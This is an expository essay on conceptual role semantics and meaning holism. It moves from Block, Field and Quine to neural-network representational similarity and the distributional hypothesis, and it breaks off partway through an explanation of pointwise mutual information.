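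Only some of a thought's effects bear on its meaning. In one of Block's examples, happy thoughts may strengthen the immune system, but that doesn't make them thoughts about immunity. A state's functional role is the whole set of its causes and effects, and its conceptual role is the part of that set that matters to perception, reasoning and decision.

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, gives an idea of how this could work in a brain. Suppose the brain stores something like sentences, which he writes in capitals, and one of them is FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. The arrow means "if … then" provided that the sentence has effects such as these:

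- Together with FELIX IS A CAT, it tends to produce FELIX IS AN ANIMAL.
- Together with FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL, it tends to prevent FELIX IS A CAT and to produce FELIX IS NOT A CAT.
- Together with the question IS FELIX AN ANIMAL?, it tends to start a search for FELIX IS A CAT.

We can describe these effects without mentioning what any of the symbols mean. Block's account has to work this way, because an account of meaning that relied on the symbols' meanings would be circular. He admits that describing a whole mind this way is daunting, but he thinks it is no more daunting than developing a causal theory of reference.

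### Why possible transitions count

A person never has most of the thoughts she could have, so those thoughts have no actual causes or effects. Harman's example is the belief that you have bathed in Coca-Cola. You have probably never held this belief, but it's clear what it would be to hold it. Harman concluded that roles belong primarily to concepts, such as the concept of bathing, and that a belief gets its content from the concepts it contains.

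Block's example is the set of claims that one twelve-figure number times another equals some particular number of about twice the length. A person can entertain any of these, including the absurd claim that nine hundred billion times itself is zero. By Block's estimate, the number of such claims has about 46 digits, while the number of seconds since the beginning of time has about 18. Hardly any of these claims has led anyone to think anything, so their contents can't depend on what they have actually led people to think.

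Even for a familiar word, the record of past use doesn't settle the meaning. Suppose a woman has so far used "blue" for all blue things and nothing else. Her record fits the meaning *blue*, but it also fits *blue until the year 2146 and green after that*. To rule out the second meaning, we have to ask what she would say about a blue vase in 2147. This is a reason to count toward a thought's meaning what it would lead to in circumstances that may never arise. But this also brings in her mistakes, since she would call some coyotes dogs. We can't simply say that she would be misusing "dog", because we are trying to explain what she means by it.

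### Field's definition

Field (1977) gave the theory its most precise form. He used the degrees of belief of a single thinker, which run from 0 for certainty that a claim is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. P(A|C) is how confident she is of A on the supposition that C. On Block's report of the definition, sentences A and B have the same conceptual role for her if and only if

P(A|C) = P(B|C) for every sentence C.

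Suppose a cook finds an unlabelled jar of white powder. She has heard of sodium chloride but doesn't know that it is table salt. Let A be "The jar contains table salt" and B be "The jar contains sodium chloride". Her confidence in each is 0.5, but that tells us very little, since she would also give 0.5 to a coin landing heads. If she supposes that the powder tastes salty, her confidence in A rises to 0.95, but her confidence in B stays at 0.5 because she has no idea what sodium chloride tastes like. One such difference is enough to give A and B different roles, although they are true in the same circumstances. For a chemist, both figures might rise to 0.95, and every other supposition might also move them together.

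If we calculate P(A|C) in the usual way, by dividing the probability of "A and C" by the probability of C, the definition can give the same role to sentences that differ in meaning. Take a biologist who is certain, as in Quine's example, that the animals with hearts are exactly the animals with kidneys. On any supposition she gives some chance of being true, she will be exactly as confident in "Rex has a heart" as in "Rex has a kidney", so the two sentences have the same role for her. The supposition "Rex has a heart but no kidney" would separate them, but she gives it a probability of zero, so we would have to divide by zero. A defender of the definition can instead treat P(A|C) as basic, so that it has a value even when she is certain that C is false. On the supposition about Rex, the first sentence then gets 1 and the second gets 0.

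Field's measure compares sentences only within one thinker. To find out whether the cook's word "salt" has the same role as a French chef's word "sel", we would have to compare her confidence in A given C with his confidence in A′ given C′, where A′ and C′ are his counterparts of A and C. But to pick out the counterparts, we would already need to know which of his sentences mean the same as hers, and that is what we were trying to find out. The same problem arises for two speakers of English, unless we assume that words with the same spelling have the same meaning. Even then, two people with different evidence would hardly ever have the same degrees of belief in everything.

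Block found the definition suggestive but didn't adopt it. One of his reasons was that Field's roles aren't quite causal. Harman had complained that a thinker of this kind never changes her mind, but only moves her confidence from, say, 0.67 to 0.52. Block wasn't persuaded, because on Field's picture that is what changing one's mind is. He was more worried that the formula describes how evidence changes a person's confidence in a hypothesis, but not how she came up with the hypothesis.

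By Harman's calculation, a thinker with thirty possible pieces of evidence would need to keep track of about a billion conditional probabilities. Nobody does this, so the numbers would have to describe an ideal reasoner. Dietz, following Field's early work, treats conceptual roles as constraints on reasonable degrees of belief, such as the requirement to be certain of logical truths. If conceptual roles instead describe how people actually reason, they may have to include people's bad habits. Some gamblers believe that tails is more likely after a run of heads, and it would be odd if this were part of what they meant by "tails". Block said he wasn't sure whether to use ideal or actual reasoning.

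### Twin Earth

In 1975 Hilary Putnam described a case that seems to show that no role inside the head could be the whole of meaning. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps, though it looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical structure, which he called XYZ. Everyone on Earth has a double there who is the same inside (ignoring the water in human bodies). When a woman on Earth thinks "Water is wet", her thought is about H₂O. Her double's thought has the same role but is about XYZ. So the two thoughts seem to differ in content even though nothing in the two women's heads differs.

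The argument also works without chemistry. In another of Block's cases, a teenager on each planet thinks "Michael Jackson struts", each about her own planet's singer. If the Twin Earth singer can't strut and a stuntman does it for him, the Earth teenager's thought is true and the Twin Earth teenager's is false.

Block answers that meaning has two factors. One is the conceptual role inside the head, which extends only as far as the senses and the muscles. Philosophers call this narrow content. The other is the relation between the representation and the world, which a causal theory of reference might explain. Either factor can stay the same while the other changes.

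| Pair of sentences | Same role in the head? | Same reference? |
|---|---|---|
| "Water is wet", on Earth and on Twin Earth | Yes | No |
| "I am ill", said by two people | Yes | No |
| "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" | No | Yes |
| "I am in danger" and "Ned Block is in danger", both said by Block | No | Yes |

The last pair shows why Block wants the inner factor. If he believes he is in danger of being run over, he will jump out of the way, but if he has forgotten who he is and believes only that Ned Block is in danger, he may stay where he is. Narrow content also explains what doubles have in common. If a man and his double both find their trousers on fire, and each believes he is standing beside a pool of what he calls "water", they will both jump in, although they are thinking about different liquids.

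Block also argues from the way psychologists explain differences between people. He imagines a bus carrying passengers from both planets, with no relevant differences in their genes or in anything that has ever affected their senses. The Earth passengers want water, and the others want XYZ. If a psychologist counted this as a psychological difference, she would have to attribute it to something that had made no difference to anybody's body. He thinks this is a reason for psychologists to count the passengers' wants as the same.

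The narrow content that the doubles share also helps to determine what each refers to. The word "I" refers to whoever is speaking, so its narrow content works like a mathematical function that takes a situation and returns a person. In the same way, the narrow content of "water" returns H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Fodor accused Block of a fallacy of subtraction, which is to remove a meaning's connection with the world and assume that what remains is still a meaning. Block was happy to call the remainder a determinant of meaning instead. That is reasonable for words, but something that isn't true or false of anything hardly seems to be a belief.

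### Roles that reach into the world

Harman replied to Putnam that conceptual roles include relations to things in the world, even past and future things, so "water" has different roles on the two planets. Philosophers call such roles long-armed, and call roles that extend no further than the body short-armed.

Extending conceptual roles into the world raises other difficulties. Suppose an astronaut from Earth lands in a sea of XYZ and radios home, "Surrounded by water." Her word now has links to XYZ, which would seem to make her message true. Harman agreed with Putnam that the message is false, and said that the relevant context is the one in which she normally uses the word. Putnam also pointed out that he could refer to elms even though he knew nothing that distinguished them from beeches. To account for this, Harman included in the role of "elm" the part the word plays in the minds of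 people who can tell the trees apart.

Block suspected that Harman was bringing in a theory of reference under another name. People can refer to Aristotle after overhearing a single conversation about him, even if they misunderstood most of it, so Harman's conceptual role would have to extend through other speakers back to ancient Greece. If we divide that role at the skin, we get Block's inner role and something very like his second factor. Block concluded that the difference between the theories might be merely verbal.

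Yet the two theories give different accounts of what a person knows about her own mind. On Harman's theory, what she means by "water" depends partly on the chemistry of water, even if she has never heard of hydrogen. She could then be unable to tell some of her own thoughts apart, which is worrying if she has to reason with them. Block can say that she knows the inner factor even if she doesn't know the outer one.

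Others deny that meaning requires anything outside the head. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, holds that an expression's meaning is its role in the complete system of expressions, so relations among symbols are enough for a computer to understand language. Putnam's argument applies directly to this view, which is the strongest version of the contextual thesis.

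### What keeps the two factors aligned

In 1992 Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a problem for the two-factor theory. If a sentence's role and its truth conditions are separate, nothing obviously prevents a sentence from having the role of "Water is greenish" but being true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Such a sentence seems absurd, since people would check it by looking at ponds and might refuse a drink because of it, even though it would be true whatever colour the water was.

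Block replied that his approach doesn't dictate which roles can go with which truth conditions, and that anyone who believes in both faces the same question. This is true but not very satisfying, because a philosopher who says the two together make up meaning has a special reason to explain why some combinations never occur.

Block had given a better answer in the 1986 paper, where he argued that the inner role determines what kind of relation reference is. He used an example from Saul Kripke. Suppose we discovered that Moses did none of the things described in the Bible, but was a travelling fig merchant who made up stories about himself. We would say that Moses hadn't done those things, not that he had never existed. This suggests that we use a name for whoever stands at the start of the right causal chain, not for whoever fits a description. Block takes this to be a fact about the role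 of names in our thinking. If he is right, the role of "water" requires it to refer to some liquid in the thinker's surroundings, and no surroundings would make "Water is greenish" a claim about the number 3. This goes further than his later remark that nothing in the approach restricts how roles and references can be combined.

Toribio (1997), in *Twin Pleas*, thinks Block's earlier answer establishes only which theory of reference is correct. She wants to know how a particular person's thoughts come to be about particular things, and why acting on them tends to succeed. The man with burning trousers jumps into the pool because of what he believes, but he is saved because the liquid in it puts out fires. Her main target is Colin McGinn, who treated the two factors as completely independent, and her objection is stronger against him than against Block. But it shows that Block needs another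 theory to connect his inner roles to the world.

Chalmers (2021), in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, gives separate explanations for two groups of representations, rather than giving every representation two kinds of meaning. A small group, mainly perceptual ones, is connected to the world in some way that doesn't depend on inference. The others get their truth conditions from their inferential links to that first group. The theory therefore doesn't have to explain how two kinds of meaning stay aligned, but it depends on a separate explanation of how the first group represents anything.

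### A framework and not yet a theory

In 1986 Block described his version of conceptual role theory as "more of a framework for a theory than a theory" and himself as far from a true believer. He compared it to the causal theory of reference, whose central idea had convinced many philosophers although no detailed version had. He thought the idea of conceptual role explained enough to be worth working out.

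He repeated the concession in his encyclopedia entry more than ten years later. Supporters still disagreed about whether roles consist of the inferences people actually make or the ones they ought to make. They also disagreed about whether to describe inference in purely causal terms, and about how to tell whether someone has corrected an old way of using a word or started a new one.

Block thought the crucial question was when two roles are the same. If one person infers that an animal is dangerous because it's a tiger, and another doesn't, they might mean different things by "tiger" or just disagree about tigers. Block had no rule for deciding which, but he guessed that a scientific account would replace the choice between same and different meanings with degrees of similarity.

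## Which connections count, and whether two minds can share a meaning

The problem Block saw with "tiger" arises for every other word. A zoo visitor may believe that tigers are animals and that this zoo has two of them. Both beliefs link "tiger" to other words. It seems obvious that only the link to "animal" is relevant to what "tiger" means, but philosophers have found it very hard to say why.

In *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, Block describes holism as the view that the content of a belief depends on its place in a whole web of beliefs. Molecularists think only a small part of the web matters, and that people with different beliefs can share that part. For instance, "chase" might mean "try to catch", whatever else somebody believes about chasing. Atomists think none of the web matters and usually explain meaning by causes in the world.

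### The argument for holism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) gives the core of the argument, which moves from some links to all of them. Extended to two people, it goes like this:

1. Some of a word's inferential links help to fix its meaning.
2. No principle separates the links that fix its meaning from the rest.
3. If some links fix its meaning and no principle separates them from the rest, then all of them do.
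4. So all of a word's links help to fix its meaning.
5. If two people differ in even one belief, every word has somewhat different links for each of them.
6. If a word has different links for two people, it means something different to each of them.
7. So two people who differ in even one belief share no concepts.

A disagreement about koalas can affect the meanings of words other than "koala". "Squirrel" is linked to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia". If "koala" means different things to two people, then the inference from "koala" to "animal" also differs between them. That inference helps determine what "animal" means, so the difference spreads to "animal" and from there to "squirrel".

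Even if no principle separates the links that matter to meaning from those that don't, it may not follow that all of them matter. No principle fixes how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but that doesn't mean all men are bald. A holist can reply that some men are clearly bald, whereas there are no clear cases of links that matter to meaning and links that don't. That reply depends on an argument of Quine's.

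### Quine's attack on truth by meaning

Philosophers call a sentence analytic if it is true because of what its words mean, like "Every bachelor is unmarried". "Every bachelor in the village owns a dog" is synthetic, because its truth also depends on facts about the village. If this distinction is sound, it supplies the missing principle that only the links behind analytic truths fix a word's meaning.

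In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), Quine examined explanations of what makes a sentence analytic, or true because of meaning, and found them circular. "Every bachelor is unmarried" might be analytic because "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms, so the sentence comes down to "Every unmarried man is unmarried". This explanation relies on synonymy, which itself needs explaining. Perhaps two expressions are synonyms if exchanging them never turns a truth into a falsehood. In ordinary factual sentences, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" pass this test, though they aren't synonyms. They fail it in sentences about what is necessarily so, since a creature could have had a heart and no kidney. But Quine thought this use of "necessarily" made sense only if we already knew which sentences were analytic.

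Quine also argued from the way people test their beliefs. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had predicted. They could have given up Newton's law of gravitation, but instead they supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune. The observation counted against their beliefs as a group, and they had to choose which to change. Quine concluded that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science". People can keep any sentence if they change enough of the others, and they might have reason to give up any sentence, even a law of logic. So we can't identify the analytic sentences as the ones that no experience could make us abandon.

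Hilary Putnam's example of robot cats illustrates the same point with an ordinary word. If we discovered that all cats had always been robots controlled from Mars, we would probably say that cats had turned out not to be animals, rather than that there had never been any cats. If so, even "Cats are animals" looks like a belief about cats, not a rule for using the word.

Quine's failure to define "analytic" in other terms doesn't prove that nothing is analytic, since many useful words are hard to define. According to the Stanford entry, philosophers have become more hopeful over the past few decades that some version of the distinction will work, though they still disagree.

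In *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, Boghossian quotes Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore as claiming that if Quine is right, conceptual role semantics is false. Fodor and Lepore find holism unacceptable because it implies that nobody shares a concept with anybody else. They also suspect that Quine is right, so they reject a premise of the argument for holism, that some inferential links fix meaning.

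### Brown cows

*Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* (Fodor and Lepore, 1991) also gives an objection that doesn't rely on comparing two people. English speakers can understand "brown cow" the first time they hear it, because they know what "brown" and "cow" mean and how English combines them. But a farmer who has been chased by his brown cows, though never by other cows, and who isn't afraid of other brown things, infers "dangerous" from "brown cow" and not from "brown" or "cow". The inferential role of the phrase doesn't seem to come from the roles of its parts. If it doesn't, and the meaning of a phrase does come from the meanings of its parts, then meaning isn't inferential role.

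A molecularist has an easy answer, though it uses the distinction that Quine attacked. On this view, the inferences from "brown cow" to "brown" and "animal" belong to its meaning, and they do come from the parts. The inference to "dangerous" only reflects what the farmer believes about cows.

Block's reply doesn't use it. He thinks a holist can say that the role of "brown" already includes the link "dangerous if it's a cow", because on a holist theory every link counts. Anyone who leaves this one out has assumed that holism is false. The reply is consistent, but it weakens the explanation of how people understand new phrases, because the farmer came to fear brown cows by meeting them, and "brown" acquired the link only then. He didn't work out the fear from what he already knew about "brown".

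McCullagh questions whether meanings have to come from single words. The objection fails if we require only that a finite set of facts settles the meanings of all the phrases in a language, because that set could include the link from "brown cow" to "dangerous". Robert Brandom similarly holds that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of simpler expressions, but not only on those of its own parts. These replies show that a role theory could account for new phrases. But linguists who assign to "dog" the set of dogs have explained far more about how sentences get their meanings than anyone has with inferential roles.

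### Living with holism

Becker (1999), in *Meaning Holism*, accepts, on grounds taken from Quine, that every inference helps to constitute meaning. If so, a woman who stops believing that dogs make good pets hasn't changed her mind about anything, because "dog" and "pet" now mean something else to her. Her brother doesn't contradict her when he says that dogs do make good pets. She can't draw a new conclusion by valid reasoning, since accepting it alters the meanings of the words in her premises. Psychologists could no longer say that thirsty people who believe there is water in front of them tend to drink it, because no two people would share that belief.

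A holist therefore needs another account of communication. One option is Block's division of meaning into a role in the head and a relation to the world. The word "dog" has different roles for the woman and her brother, but they are talking about the same animals, so only one of them can be right. This explains their disagreement, but only through reference, since the conceptual role of "dog" contributes nothing to what they share.

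Akeel Bilgrami suggests that only the beliefs relevant to a conversation count. If a host offers a guest sugar for her coffee, the relevant beliefs are about what sugar looks and tastes like, and they share those. It doesn't matter that only one of them knows the history of the sugar trade. The proposal works less well when they disagree about sugar itself, because then they don't share a relevant belief. Bilgrami excludes such beliefs from the shared content by stipulation. But a guest who thinks sugar is bad for her will refuse it, and a psychologist explaining her refusal would have to include that belief.

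Others make meaning depend on the links that a community accepts, or on the inferences people ought to make. But experts change their minds about something every day, so meanings based on what a community accepts would keep changing. The inferences people ought to make are more stable, but not entirely stable. We may infer from "This is gold" that it costs less per ounce than platinum, and a change in prices could make that inference wrong without changing what "gold" means.

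A holist can hold that different links sometimes produce the same meaning. The result of a committee vote depends on every member's vote, yet one member can usually change hers without changing the result. Similarly, the meaning of "dog" might depend on everything a person believes, while many different sets of beliefs give it the same meaning. The Stanford entry points out that arguments against atomism and molecularism support at most this weaker form of holism. A holist who takes this view still has to explain how beliefs determine a meaning, as a committee's rules specify how votes determine a result.

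### A privileged set of links

Molecularists try to identify which links count toward a word's meaning. In a 1998 article in *Linguistic Inquiry*, Fodor and Lepore list some familiar candidates, such as the inferences from "x is a dog" to "x is an animal" and from "x killed y" to "y died", and add that theories disagree about which inferences to include. The rules for "and" are the best case, since it is hard to see what else the word could mean. It is also hard to imagine discovering that people can kill someone who doesn't die. "Dog" and "tiger" are harder cases, because people can discover surprising things about animals. Such links may therefore exist for some words but not for most nouns.

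### Similar meanings instead of the same meaning

Block suggested that two people's meanings need only be similar, not identical. A child and a zoologist don't mean exactly the same thing by "tiger", but their meanings are close enough for the child to heed the zoologist's warning. This sounds like common sense, and Harman and many others have made similar suggestions.

It is hard for the holist to explain what makes two meanings similar, because appealing to shared beliefs assumes that other words already have shared meanings. A husband and wife seem to share most of their beliefs about cats, such as that cats are mammals and make good pets. But they share these beliefs only if "mammal" and "pet" mean the same to both of them, which the holist denies. For some words, even the apparent overlap is small. Someone who has never been to Omaha has very few of the beliefs about it that a person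 who grew up there has.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, doubt that similarity would be much use even if we could define it. Things are always similar in some respect, and it can matter a great deal which respect that is. If Nixon is in a coma on his deathbed, his state is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is still false. An imitation diamond is very like a diamond, but it won't satisfy someone who wants a diamond. A landscape with a tiger in it may look almost the same as one without, but animals need to tell them apart.

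The Nixon example is less damaging to Block, because he lets reference determine truth and needs similarity only for the inner role. The diamond example does affect him, because he wants to use the inner role to explain what people do. He would need to show that the relevant differences between two people's roles are too small to affect the behaviour he is explaining.

### Churchland's positions in a space

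The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed a way to measure similarity without counting shared beliefs. Suppose a neural network has three units in its middle, or hidden, layer. Each input activates these units to some degree, say 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, and we can treat the three numbers as a position inside a cube. Training tends to put inputs that the network treats alike close together. Churchland identified concepts with positions or regions in such a space. He thought people probably used at least twenty dimensions for faces.

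Fodor and Lepore replied that closeness makes sense only within a single space. For your concept of a tiger and mine to occupy similar positions, our spaces need the same dimensions, and then we have to explain what makes two dimensions the same. In their example, one person's concept of Nebraska is placed partly by its distance from Guadalajara, while another person has never heard of Guadalajara. Churchland's theory had no rule for deciding how similar the two concepts are.

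They also asked what gives the dimensions their meaning. If one dimension stands for redness because red things cause changes along it, then a mental symbol for dogs could presumably get its meaning from dogs in the same way, and the space would be unnecessary. Churchland could answer with Chalmers's division between a small group of representations tied directly to the world and a larger group that depends on inference.

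Musil (2020) notes in *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* that even two copies of one network, trained separately, will learn different vectors for the same words, because training begins from random numbers. A single vector therefore has no significance outside its own model.

### Comparing distances

In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998; journal version 2000), Laakso and Cottrell tried to answer Fodor and Lepore by comparing distances instead of positions. Suppose one network puts red, yellow and blue at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, and another puts them at 20, 22 and 30. The positions differ, but the distances between the colours are 1, 4 and 5 in the first network and 2, 8 and 10 in the second, which is the same pattern at twice the size.

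For *m* inputs there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 such distances in each network. Laakso and Cottrell calculated the correlation between the two lists,

r = corr( d_A(i, j), d_B(i, j) ) over all pairs of inputs i and j,

where d_A(i, j) is the distance between the states that inputs i and j produce in network A. A correlation of 1 means that the patterns match perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The networks can have different numbers of units, and nobody has to know what any unit stands for.

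Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a set of measurements of light at different wavelengths, which they encoded in four ways: as 12 decimal numbers, as 96 binary digits, as a pattern in which five units represented each measurement, and as just the sample's number in the list. They compared the four encodings to species with different sense organs. In one experiment every network had three hidden units, and in another the number varied from one to ten. Networks with only one or two hidden units failed to learn the task.

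| Networks compared | Correlation between distances |
|---|---|
| Same kind of input, different random starting weights | Above 0.87 |
| Decimal, binary and five-unit inputs, compared with one another | Above 0.8 |
| Same kind of input, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.934 on average |
| Decimal inputs and list numbers, in the experiment that varied the hidden units | About 0.3 |

The networks with different numbers of hidden units are the best evidence against Fodor and Lepore, because their spaces had similar structures despite having different numbers of dimensions. These structures weren't copies of the inputs, since the correlation between inputs and hidden states averaged only 0.232 for the decimal inputs.

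The evidence about different senses is much weaker. The decimal and five-unit inputs had a correlation of nearly 1 before any training, so we would expect networks trained on them to agree. The list-number inputs were different, and the correlation for networks trained on them fell to about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought this was probably because these networks had received less training. In the earlier experiment, the correlations with the list-number networks had been only somewhat lower than the rest.

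The networks also had a good deal in common by design, since the experimenters taught them all the same five categories. To compare distances across networks, the experimenters had to know which state in each network went with which colour sample. So the comparison relied on a shared world to match up the states, as well as on the relations among the states.

Fodor and Lepore answered Churchland, who had called the work decisive, by distinguishing two kinds of space. In a neural space each dimension is the activity of a neuron, while in a semantic space it is a property such as hardness or weight. They thought Churchland had mistaken a measure of how similar brain states are for a measure of how similar their contents are. They imagined two people who agree about how hard, heavy and dark rocks are, but one of them also has a scale for how alive things are and thinks rocks are livelier than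 turtles. It would be odd to say that the two have similar concepts of a rock just because they agree on the other three scales.

Laakso and Cottrell's method could detect this difference if the inputs included both rocks and turtles, because the distance between them would change. A test that used only rocks would miss it. The result therefore depends on the experimenter's choice of inputs, which is a version of Fodor and Lepore's point about respects. Fodor and Lepore's main complaint also stands, because Laakso and Cottrell assumed, as Churchland did, that distances capture content, and their correlations don't show this.

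Neuroscientists have used the same kind of comparison to relate computer models to brain recordings, where it is hard to say which unit of the model corresponds to which part of the recording (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008, *Representational Similarity Analysis*). Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such comparisons can mislead researchers about mechanisms. For example, one system might recognise animals by shape and another by the texture of their coats. If shape and texture vary together in the test pictures, the distances between pictures could be very similar in both systems.

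### Whether large networks converge

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks become more alike as they get larger and better, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains it, pictures and sentences are different projections of one underlying reality, and the networks approach a representation of its statistical structure. For example, dark clouds appear with rain in both photographs and weather reports, so a network could learn the association from either.

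According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), the evidence for the hypothesis comes from the overlap between neighbours. For a photograph of a wet street, for example, an image model gives the ten closest photographs, and a language model gives the ten captions closest to the caption of the wet street. If four of those captions belong to photographs among the image model's ten, the overlap is 0.4. This is a fairly weak kind of agreement. Two models could have the same neighbours everywhere and still arrange the neighbourhoods very differently, whereas the hypothesis claims that the models approach a common representation.

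Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, concluded that only the neighbourhoods converge. According to Shi and colleagues, correcting the scores for chance did not remove the growth of neighbour overlap with model size, but it largely removed the growth in a measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities. Shi and colleagues showed that the correction itself can produce this result when researchers compare many layers and keep only the highest score. They regard convergence of the whole pattern as an open question.

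*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that image and language models agree on large-scale relations as well as local ones, even after a correction for chance, and that larger models generally agree more. The agreement is much weaker when the test requires distances to match more strictly. This weaker agreement matters for Laakso and Cottrell's proposal that two states represent the same thing only if they stand in the same distance relations. On present evidence, large models agree better about which things are related than about how far apart they are.

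Some of the similarity may have little to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion adjustable weights, and found that models with random weights were more alike than trained ones. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a high similarity score isn't by itself evidence of shared knowledge. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to similar designs and similar text. But it also reports almost no similarity between the models' initial word vectors and more in the layers after them, which had learned to transform those vectors, so the design of the networks doesn't explain all of the similarity.

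In 2025 Jha and colleagues found a method that did not need the matched states Laakso and Cottrell had relied on. According to *Representing Beauty* (2025), a paper on aesthetics, they translated vectors from one model's space into another's without any examples of which vectors correspond, rather as one might line up two unlabelled star maps, drawn at different angles and scales, by the shapes of the constellations. This is a stronger result than a high correlation, because it suggests that the relations among the vectors can be enough to identify each one's counterpart. At least for these models, it answers Fodor and Lepore's claim that positions in different spaces cannot be compared.

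But we can know that two states are counterparts without knowing what either means. Someone who reads neither Finnish nor Estonian might learn to match the words of one with those of the other and still not know which words are about rain. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a similar objection to Huh and colleagues, and connects it with the problem of the frog that snaps at flies and sometimes at bees. If two frogs have the same brain state when either insect passes, that doesn't settle whether the state is about flies or about flies-or-bees. The paper recommends looking at the tasks a system uses its representations for.

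That would also suit a conceptual role theorist, who cares about what a state leads to as well as what it resembles. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that the agreement between language models was mostly in the layers that process the input, before the models reach an answer, and was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Two models could place "The brakes have failed" close to all the same sentences and still give a driver different advice. On a conceptual role theory, they would then share only part of the sentence's meaning.

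## Co-occurrence: measuring a word's meaning by its neighbours

Language models represent "tea" and "coffee" similarly largely because the two words occur in similar sentences. The distributional hypothesis is the claim that words used in similar textual contexts have similar meanings. Two linguists, Zellig Harris in the United States and J. R. Firth in Britain, usually get the credit for it. Both wrote before computers could count words on a large scale. Harris took a word's context to be the surrounding speech or writing, while Firth also included the people involved and what they were doing.

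### Oculists and eye-doctors

Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, defined a word's distribution as the sum of all its environments, where an environment is the other elements that occur with the word in an utterance, each in its position. He wanted to describe a whole language from such facts, without relying on meaning. For example, thinking about the meanings of "persist" and "person" doesn't help much in deciding whether each word has two meaningful parts. Harris divided "persist" in two because it fits a pattern with "consist", "resist", "pertain" and "contain", and left "person" whole because it fits no such pattern.

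Harris then applied the method to meaning. "Eye-doctor" can replace "oculist" in almost any sentence, except a few about the words themselves, such as one explaining that an oculist is an eye-doctor with a fancier name. "Lawyer" can replace "oculist" in some sentences but sounds odd in others, such as one about having your eyes examined by the same oculist for twenty years. He suggested asking people to fill the gap in sentences with "oculist" removed, without mentioning meaning to them. He thought that the more two words differ in meaning, the more their environments will usually differ.

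His claim was fairly modest. Nobody could list all of a word's environments, and he didn't think such a list would fully define its meaning. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had suggested the oculist example, doubted that differences in meaning could be matched with differences in distribution at all.

Harris agreed that meaning affects what people say. Someone may say "oculist" near "eyes" because of what "oculist" means. But each choice also adds to a stock of familiar combinations, which influences later choices. Meaning and word combinations could therefore influence each other, so meaning need not come first.

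### What Firth meant by company

Firth's version is famous for the line "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". His example in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis* (1957) was "ass", which English speakers often use in phrases like "you silly ass". Firth called this habitual co-occurrence "collocation" and held that it was one part of a word's meaning. For instance, "cow" often occurs with "milk" but "tigress" doesn't, so collocation helps distinguish the two words' meanings.

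On the same page, Firth warned readers not to confuse collocation with context. He studied meaning at several levels, including sound and grammar, the widest of which he called the context of situation. This includes the people involved, what they say and do, the relevant objects and events, and the effect of the words. Suppose a man looks out of the window and says "Rain", and his wife runs out to bring in the washing. The context here includes the man, his wife, the washing and her running out. It doesn't include their private thoughts, since Firth rejected Ogden and Richards's view that meaning was a relation in a hidden mental process.

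Firth took the idea from the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, who wrote that context "must burst the bonds of mere linguistics" and take in the general conditions under which people speak a language (quoted in Senft 2005, *Bronislaw Malinowski and Linguistic Pragmatics*). Malinowski also described phatic communion, which is talk whose main purpose is to be sociable. According to *Malinowski's last word on the anthropological approach to language*, exchanging words in this way creates a bond between speaker and hearer, whatever the words convey. Two neighbours who remark on the rain over a fence may use the same words as a weather forecaster, and only the situation shows that they are being sociable.

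Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, argue that computer scientists cite Harris and Firth together as if they had one theory, when their views of context were in many ways opposed. Harris accepted that the situation helps people understand words, but he kept it out of linguistics. Researchers who had large collections of text but no record of the situations it came from could use only the surrounding words as context. Harris's and Firth's theories also had less to do with the early methods than the citations suggest, because most papers on word vectors in the 1990s cited neither man. Firth had himself complained about linguists who piled up trivialities and treated them statistically.

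Durt (2025), in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, distinguishes co-text, the text around a word, from context, which also includes the situation, the speaker's purpose, the shared culture and much else. "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm, depending on context. Distributional methods measure co-text, and Durt objects to calling it context. But the two overlap, because people also write about situations. If a novel describes the man at the window and his wife running for the washing, those descriptions are co-text for "rain". Durt accepts that co-text can make up for a surprising amount of missing context, but thinks no description could include all of it.

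### From counts to vectors

To measure a word's distribution, a program needs a rule for what counts as a neighbour. *What Large Language Models Know* (2024) uses a window of two words on each side, which stops at the ends of sentences. In "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dogs", the neighbours of "fox" are "quick", "brown", "jumped" and "over". The program moves the window through the text and counts every pair.

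Suppose that a small collection of text gives the following counts for three words and three contexts:

| | drink | hot | wall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| coffee | 16 | 14 | 0 | 30 |
| brick | 0 | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 36 | 28 | 36 | 100 |

Raw counts give too much weight to common words. In a real text, "the" would be one of the closest companions of nearly every noun. So the next step is to compare each count with what we would expect by chance. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

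PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

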